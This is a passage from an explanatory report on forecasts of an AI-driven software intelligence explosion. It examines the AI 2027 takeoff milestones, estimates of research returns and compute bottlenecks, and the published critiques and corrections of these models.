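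Kokotajlo and Lifland's discounts are consistent with both sides of this argument. Similarity between copies reduces coders' progress by at most a fifth, because a program either works or fails and human colleagues can still help. It could reduce the progress of researchers who choose their own directions by anywhere from almost nothing to almost three quarters. The SAR's multiplier would be about 50 with the smallest reduction and about 13 with the largest.

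### Choosing the experiments

The estimate for the superhuman coder assumes that humans still choose the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI can choose them, using eight AI research problems such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so coding skill had little effect on the outcome. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

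The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. If AI can choose experiments this well inside a company, the multiplier for an AI that also does all the coding should be higher than 5. But a company's problems are harder to judge than those in TasteVal, where every experiment gets a clear score, usually within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well AI decides which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of research taste.

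None of the 540 classified final submissions from models contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this may reflect the problems more than the models. The models were more clearly weak at judging results. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for an improvement.

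The study also gives some evidence on whether more thinking can make up for scarce chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed when they gave large numbers of researchers a factor of 3. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with its computing time but cost 53% more. The 95% range for that efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to about a doubling.

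## Whether AI progress speeds itself up

A progress multiplier, such as the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to the superhuman AI researcher, measures how much AI speeds up research at one moment. It leaves out the feedback loop, in which better software provides more AI researchers but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If the gain in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

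### The feedback equation

Most models of this loop borrow an equation that economists use for research in general. Chan and colleagues use a version that amounts to

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β.

*A* is software efficiency, so a company that doubles *A* gets the same results from half the computing power. *E* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

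Suppose that AI does all of the research and the company's chips stay the same. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of copies the chips can run, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* in the equation leaves

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if β is larger, progress slows down. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold for an explosion is *r* = 1.

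The simplest case is λ = 1, where adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive. At *r* = 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so each doubling of efficiency takes √2, or about 1.41, times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce is also twice as large by then, so the doubling takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much effort as the one before, so a workforce twice the size needs about 1.35 times as long.

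| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 39 months | 53 years |

At *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software can't keep improving without limit, so *r* must eventually drop below 1 as researchers approach physical limits.

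Progress can still come in a large burst at the start when *r* is below 1. If the AI researchers begin with a multiplier of 25, all the times in the table are divided by 25. Ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 then take about two years, although each is slower than the last. The multiplier sets the initial speed, while *r* determines whether later doublings take more or less time, and a forecast of fast takeoff needs only one of them to be high.

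### Estimates of r from past research

Forecasters estimate *r* by comparing how fast software efficiency improved with how fast research effort grew. If both grew steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubled per year divided by the number of times effort doubled per year. For example, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency doubled about 1.4 times a year. If research effort doubled once a year over the same period, *r* would be about 1.4.

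*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates. One comes from Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought, and two come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made the estimate for computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
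| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The measure of effort is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. This leaves out people who did unpublished work at companies and people in neighbouring fields who contributed to the progress. If their numbers grew faster or slower than the number counted, the estimate of *r* is wrong.

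A more serious problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stops growing, so *r* would be lower than the historical record suggests. When Ho and Whitfill used data on companies and counted computing power as an input alongside staff, they got returns below 1.

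The value of *r* could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as further training on specific skills and better tools for agents. And the equation treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a great one.

### How big and how fast

Davidson and Houlden combined their range for *r* with guesses about how much automation would speed up research at the start and how far software could improve before reaching a ceiling. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

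The ceiling on software improvement is the weakest part of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden set it by asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. In a discussion on Forethought's post about the paper, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would put more probability on very large intelligence explosions.

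Chan and colleagues made a simpler calculation without a ceiling. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. They started from the current pace, with software improvements doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

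But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume the opposite, known as the stepping-on-toes effect, and tests of agent teams support their assumption. The next table keeps *r* the same and lowers λ.

| λ | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 360-fold | 17 months |
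| 1 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 15 million-fold | 44 months |

The time needed grows only 2.6-fold, but the efficiency gain grows about 40,000-fold. With strong stepping on toes, an explosion could reach the ceiling on efficiency long before progress became ten times as fast. So a forecaster can't infer much about the size of an explosion from an *r* above 1 without also knowing λ and the ceiling.

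All of these calculations also apply the equation far outside the conditions in which economists tested it. The fields they studied grew by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would involve growth of hundreds of percent or more.

### Cheaper copies and more capable copies

The standard equation uses a single measure of software quality, *A*, for both making AI cheaper to run and making it more capable. Tadepalli argues that these affect research differently and that an explosion needs both. In the equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

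Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which have to be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. It rises when AI does a task better or uses less computing power to do it.

If AI becomes more efficient but its share of the tasks doesn't grow, humans become the bottleneck, because they still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another, automating half of the tasks could raise research output at most 6-fold, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% could raise it at most 370-fold. If extra work on one task could not make up for less work on another, the limits would be 2-fold and 10-fold.

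If AI becomes more capable but nothing else improves, computing power becomes the bottleneck. AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to supply the work of another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, research output can at most double.

Each side therefore has its own returns. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, the efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. In the long run, research can grow only as fast as the slower-growing of the labour supply and the limit, so an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

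Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at AI companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements, which disagree badly:

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns if this alone is right |
|---|---|---|
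| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Only those gains in language models that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The bottom row matters because most of the gains that researchers traced in language models between 2012 and 2023 grew with the size of the training run. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep getting more out of old ideas by enlarging its runs. But it can still look for new ideas that work at its current size, so 0.1 is probably far too low. Excluding that measurement from the average would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26.

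The capability returns are higher, at 3.45, but there is less evidence for them. No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for about 46% of the growth. Tadepalli estimated from the time people took on METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still requires humans.

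That 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the figure to 30% and lowers capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so they may be easier to automate than research work of the same length.

Tadepalli combined these uncertainties by drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the capability returns were high enough, so the cost of running AI prevented an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect scattered evidence from past AI development. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. When the draws are sorted by that rate,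 an explosion happened in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to the scenarios in *AI 2027*. In the model, some tasks always remain for humans, so it does not cover a company that has automated everything. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, although such AI drives much of the later acceleration in *AI 2027*.

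### Why experiments can cap the gain

Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments, as does the basic feedback equation. Both count only the chips that run AI researchers. To include experiments, economists treat research as the output of two inputs, labour and experiment compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other.

If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, and extra labour helps less and less. With labour and experiment compute both set to 1 at the start, the usual formula for research output is

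[*γ* × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, the exponent on labour is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is a cap that no amount of labour can exceed:

maximum speed-up = (1/*γ*)^(σ/(1−σ)).

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson reports that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This cap depends heavily on σ and also on the weight of compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds of research spending.

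| σ | Cap if compute has half the weight | Cap if compute has two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |

Economic models of AI usually set σ between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how labour and machinery replace each other in the wider economy. If the same values applied to labour and experiments, even unlimited AI labour would make research at most four times as fast, which would rule out the survey-based multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. If σ were 0.9, the cap would hardly matter for the first part of a takeoff. Small differences in σ, which would be hard to measure, therefore determine whether the speed-up is modest or enormous.

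Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion that never hits a cap depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research. With a labour share of one third, *r* must exceed 3, which is higher than any central estimate in the table of past research. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

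### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should then buy far more compute per employee. If the two are complements, compute per employee should change only a little.

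They estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a company whose computing costs fall by 10% relative to wages uses about 31% more compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need some that are close in size to the company's largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even compared with wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers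 add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

More efficient software would not help with this shortage. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for an experiment, it also halves the compute needed for the frontier model that the experiment has to resemble. A company that uses the savings to train a larger model can therefore run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

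The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest gap is in the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

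This assumption weakens the second estimate the most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no examples of companies with more or fewer of them. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it seems to fit the data almost perfectly. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is based on better data, but it doesn't account for the growing size of the models that researchers are trying to improve.

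### Whether to run AI researchers at all

The experiment bottleneck is a problem for forecasts of huge AI workforces, because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a company's human researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra ideas of the same quality don't help, and the chips would be better used for testing. Inference Magazine therefore concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher until its ideas are better than the best human's.

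The article's main evidence is a remark by Sholto Douglas, then a Gemini researcher at Google DeepMind, that the model's development might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. The article also argues that a well-run company will always be short of compute. A research cluster costs billions of dollars, while a researcher costs at most a few million a year, so any company with idle chips should hire people until the chips are busy.

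Douglas's estimate also provides a way to check the conclusion. In Dean's budget for late 2027, AI researchers get 6% of the leading company's chips and experiments get 35%. Shutting down every AI researcher and giving their chips to experiments would increase experiment compute by 17%. At the rate Douglas suggested, that extra compute would make research about 12% faster. So the chips are better used for AI researchers if those researchers speed up research by more than 12%. They can do that by making experiments more productive, even if they have no original ideas.

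One way is to make experiments smaller. Researchers already use results from small models to predict how large ones will behave, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. But some methods that help small models harm large ones, and researchers often find out only by trying them on large models. A fixed gain also speeds up research only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, which would require the predictions to keep improving as models grew.

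AI researchers could also waste less compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected of the superhuman coder. This is probably the most certain of the gains, but it is limited too, because a company can't save more compute than it was wasting.

Better research taste could speed up progress more. An AI that can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it, so its advantage doesn't depend on the number of chips, and each new generation could predict better than the last. Inference Magazine accepts that this could make progress much faster than it expects. But it doubts there is much room for improvement, because very able people with decades of experience already decide which experiments to run.

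Later evidence counts against that doubt, at least for small problems. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 already needed less computing time than the best human experts. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Neither result shows that AI can judge which methods will still work in a frontier training run, where a wrong choice is most expensive. But together they make it hard to argue that human researchers' judgement is close to the best possible.

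The objection is therefore much stronger against AI that only produces more ideas of ordinary quality than against AI that chooses and runs experiments better. It also weakens as AI needs less compute to run. If the compute needed to run each copy halves, the company can run the same AI workforce on half as many chips and use the freed chips for experiments.

### The evidence in late 2026

Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that a software intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence. The paper's 21 co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think the evidence on diminishing returns leans towards an explosion, because Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are above 1. They call the evidence on experiment compute mixed because nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow with frontier models,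 which is also why Whitfill and Wu got two answers.

There is less evidence on the other obstacles. The supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace. AI research depends on this text less than many fields do, because an agent can change a program, run it and learn from the result. On tasks that resist automation, Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks remain for humans. But nobody has data on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow research.

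Training time could become a problem sooner than the overview's calculation suggests. Large training runs can take three months or more. In the calculation that reaches a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, the third doubling of efficiency takes only 2.6 months, and by the end a doubling takes about two weeks. At that pace, a model would be several doublings out of date before its training finished. Companies can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

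They also conclude that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed for progress to keep speeding itself up, but were probably getting close. That level depends on *r* and σ, so the conclusion is no more certain than those two numbers.

### Data that would separate the cases

Much of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. To estimate σ properly, economists need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how that division changes from year to year. Those figures would replace the fixed ratio of one third in Whitfill and Wu's data. With records of experiment sizes, economists could also check whether experiments have grown as fast as the largest training runs. If useful experiments have stayed small while frontier models grew, the higher estimate of σ becomes much more credible.

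Records alone may not be enough, because companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A company could, for example, halve the chips of some teams and let them use as much AI labour as they liked. If those teams kept up with the others, labour could replace compute. If they fell far behind, σ would be low.

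The most valuable measurement for *r* is how quickly the cost of running frontier models falls at a fixed level of performance, and how much faster it falls when a company puts more effort into reducing it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Better data on capability may be easier to get. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Repeated ratings for each category would show directly how fast the human share of research is shrinking, so economists would no longer have to infer it from 15 long tasks.

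## From milestones to dates in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

When Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast takeoff in April 2025, nobody had reliable values for *r* or σ, so they started by asking how many years a company that had built a superhuman coder (SC) would need to reach the next milestone if only its human researchers could do the research. Dividing that number by the progress multiplier gives the time the same step takes with AI's help.

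The forecast goes in three steps from the SC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and finally to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The SIAR's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The human-only estimates assume that the company's staff and chips stay fixed and that no training run uses more computing power than the SC's did, so all progress has to come from better software.

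Lifland told AXRP that dividing the years humans would need by the multiplier works because the multiplier compares AI and human researchers who start from the same software and face the same remaining problems. Both slow down as ideas get harder to find, and the estimate of human years already includes this slowdown. If humans would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year.

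### Estimating the human years

For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack:

| What the SC needs to become an SAR | Probability | Human years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| New training tasks that take no more computing power | 25% | 2 |
| New training tasks that take much more computing power | 30% | 5 |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from far less data | 30% | 5 |

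The AI 2027 takeoff forecast summarises the last three cases as a median of 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. All of these numbers are judgements. The estimate for the scientific case, for example, is based on the argument that AI researchers have overcome similar barriers within years rather than decades.

They derived the 19 years from SAR to SIAR from a doubling rule, under which each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of the AI's labour by the same amount. They guessed that AI as good as the company's median researcher would arrive after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that humans would need 5 more to reach the SAR. Cumulative effort would then grow from 10 to 15 years, or 1.5-fold. The gap from SAR to SIAR is by definition twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold twice more:

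15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years.

They guessed that the last jump, from SIAR to ASI, is 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR, with an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5. The same rule gives about 80 human years when every input is at its median. Their simulation, which draws the inputs at random, gave a median of 95 years.

### Turning human years into calendar time

The multiplier rises during each step, from 5 at the SC to 25 at the SAR, 250 at the SIAR and 2,000 at ASI. The first two values come from the lists of gains and the surveys of researchers. For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey answer estimating that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast with the best researchers' taste as with the median researchers' taste, if nothing else changed. Two gaps of this size multiply progress by about 10. For ASI, they guessed a further factor of 8.

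Kokotajlo and Lifland published simulation results but no formula for the calendar time. One can be reconstructed from their note that the multiplier rises exponentially. Suppose it grows by the same percentage with each human year of progress. If a step takes *H* human years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is

*T* = (*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

For the first step, dividing 4 years by the starting multiplier of 5 would give 0.8 years, and dividing by the final multiplier of 25 would give 0.16 years. The formula averages over the multiplier's rise and gives 0.4 years.

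| Step | Human years, median (80% range) | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5–10), or 0 with 15% probability | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The reconstruction matches the published medians except in the first row, which differs because of the 15% chance that the SC is already an SAR. Counting those cases as zero lowers the median from 4 human years to about 3.4, which takes 0.34 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the top of the 80% range for the second step, but this is probably a misprint for 5.6, since the formula gives 5.9 and their own date range for the SIAR ends in 2034.

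With the SC fixed at March 2027, the takeoff forecast's simulation put the SAR in July 2027, the SIAR in November 2027 and ASI in April 2028. The whole sequence takes 13 months, although the medians for the three steps add up to only about 10. The total is longer because each step has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median of the sum higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland gave a similar example from his later forecasts on the AXRP podcast, in which the median dates of two milestones were three years apart but the median gap between them was 1.25 years.

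### Which inputs matter most

The surveys of researchers did not settle whether the SAR's multiplier would be 10 or 50, and the multipliers for the SIAR and ASI depend on that number. By the formula, the three steps take 1.7 years with a multiplier of 10 and about six and a half months with 50, so a fivefold difference in the multiplier changes the total about threefold.

The human years matter far more. The next table varies only the 5-year guess for the gap between AI that matches the median researcher and the SAR. The first and last rows use the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that guess.

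| Median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Calendar time for the last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human year | 2.3 human years | 4.4 human years | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 1.9 years |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

Lifland called the human years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the ideas, and Lifland extrapolated them roughly to the later milestones.

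The guess of 5 years also assumes an optimistic value of *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that *r* is about 4 if effort grows 1.5-fold while the multiplier grows about fivefold. That is more than twice the highest central estimate from past research, and Davidson had lowered his own from 2 to 1.2. Under the same doubling rule, going from SAR to SIAR would take 89 human years, or 1.4 calendar years instead of 0.3, if *r* were 2, and about 520 human years, or 8 calendar years, if it were 1.2.

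They defended the higher value by arguing that the usual estimates measure the wrong thing. Economists measure how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. For takeoff, it matters more how much extra computing power an old algorithm would need to match a new result. It may need an enormous amount, or no amount may be enough. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to expect *r* to be higher than the efficiency data suggest, but it doesn't show that *r* is 4, and they acknowledged that gains of this kind are harder to measure.

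Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also made estimates. They expected the first step to take 0.55 years. Three of them estimated that the second step would take humans 11.5 years without AI, but one calendar year with it, an average speed-up of about 12-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected humans to need longer for that step, but their forecast has an average AI speed-up of about 64-fold.

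### A median of one year and a tail beyond 2100

Takeoff is fast in the median case because the multiplier grows faster than the difficulty. Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the average multiplier rises from 10 to 64 to almost 600, so each step takes less time than the last.

In an unlucky draw, the human years grow enormously while the multipliers stay the same. If the SAR takes 25 human years instead of 5, the last step takes 18,000 human years, or about 30 calendar years. A last jump five times as large as expected has a similar effect. If both happen together, the last step takes about 60 billion human years, or 100 million calendar years even with the full multiplier. A last step of about 43,000 human years pushes ASI past 2100, and more than a tenth of the simulated runs ended that late.

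This tail is hard to see in the published graph. A reader commenting on Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) asked how the 90th percentile could lie beyond 2100 when the curve seemed to drop to zero around 2032. Others explained that the probability for any single year after 2032 is below 1%, but that these small probabilities continue for a very long time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the top of their range for the last step, a million human years, was probably too high. But they considered it at least conceivable that, with no new chips, software progress would slow dramatically before ASI. The tail therefore mostly represents the possibility that better software isn't enough, so it is a poor guide to when ASI would arrive if people keep building data centres. The forecast also treats the four multipliers as exactly known, which makes the spread of dates around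 the median too narrow.

### The forecast of the start date

*AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic with FutureSearch, gives the evidence for the assumed March 2027 start. Its simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes humans. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

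They disagreed about the horizon an SC needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, apart from any speed-up due to AI research, and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years of work requires about 16 doublings, which would take six years at a constant pace or three if the doublings speed up. After adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research, this method gave Lifland a median date of August 2027.

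A second method estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without automatic feedback. Lifland's median under this method was December 2028. The overall forecasts were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models, and the forecasters answered it point by point that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. One objection was that the accelerating curve predicts an infinite time horizon by the end of 2028 even if today's horizon is 15 nanoseconds. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

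The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the pace depends on how capable AI already is. They also defended acceleration itself, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since the horizon measures only tasks that people can do. They added that very long tasks require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on some should carry over to others. These are reasonable grounds to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't establish its rate or when it would start. Lifland told AXRP that the original 10% was a crude choice. The forecasters also agreed with titotal that several curves fit METR's few data points and lead to very different dates.

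Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in earlier years. This exposed a bug in the code, which used a multiplier of 3.06 halfway through the rise from 1.1 to 8.5, where the forecasters had intended 1.87. Fixing it moved the median date for the SC 9 months later. An earlier revision, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already moved the date 18 months later. Most of that shift came from correcting the assumption that a doubled multiplier would double progress compared with 2024, even though the easier ideas would be gone by then.

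Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 and called such corrections normal in a young field. They are right that 30% is still a serious possibility, but the median moved by more than two years, about twice the length of the whole projected takeoff.

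### Which objections reach the takeoff forecast

Most of titotal's specific objections affect only the start date. The takeoff forecast doesn't use time horizons or RE-Bench, so the shape of the curve and the required horizon have no effect on the time from SC to ASI. The mistake about harder ideas doesn't affect that time either, because the human years already include them. Even the bug would hardly matter at such high multipliers, because applying the intended method to the rise from 5 to 25 lengthens the first step by about 2%.

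The broader criticism that the models rest on intuition applies more strongly to the takeoff forecast. The start-date forecast at least extends a measured trend, but nobody has measured anything like the years of human work needed to get from an SAR to an SIAR. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added the same warning to both forecasts, saying that they rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

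Newman raised the familiar objection that tasks AI cannot speed up would slow takeoff itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones rule this out by definition, since an SAR has to beat the best humans at every part of the job, including any part that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Newman accepted this and withdrew the point in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025). But he thought the estimates of human years might be too low, because a stricter definition makes each milestone harder to reach. Projects also tend to take longer than planners expect, and correcting for that would raise the human years without changing the multiplier.

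Newman also continued to doubt the highest multipliers. At a multiplier of 2,000, a task that takes up one two-thousandth of human research time would halve the gain if AI could neither speed it up nor avoid it. In the median case, however, multipliers that high barely affect the forecast. If the multiplier stopped rising at 250, the three steps would take 1.1 years by the formula instead of 0.9. If it stopped at 25, they would take five years. The one-year forecast therefore depends mostly on whether AI can become a much better researcher than any human.

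For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI with vastly superhuman research skills would need only a modest further improvement to surpass people at everything else. Another commenter thought such an important assumption needed more support. Lifland answered that skill at long, varied projects should transfer to other fields, and that an AI that learns from little data could quickly pick up the knowledge it lacked. He agreed that the forecast had not justified the assumption properly, because "we didn't get around to it".

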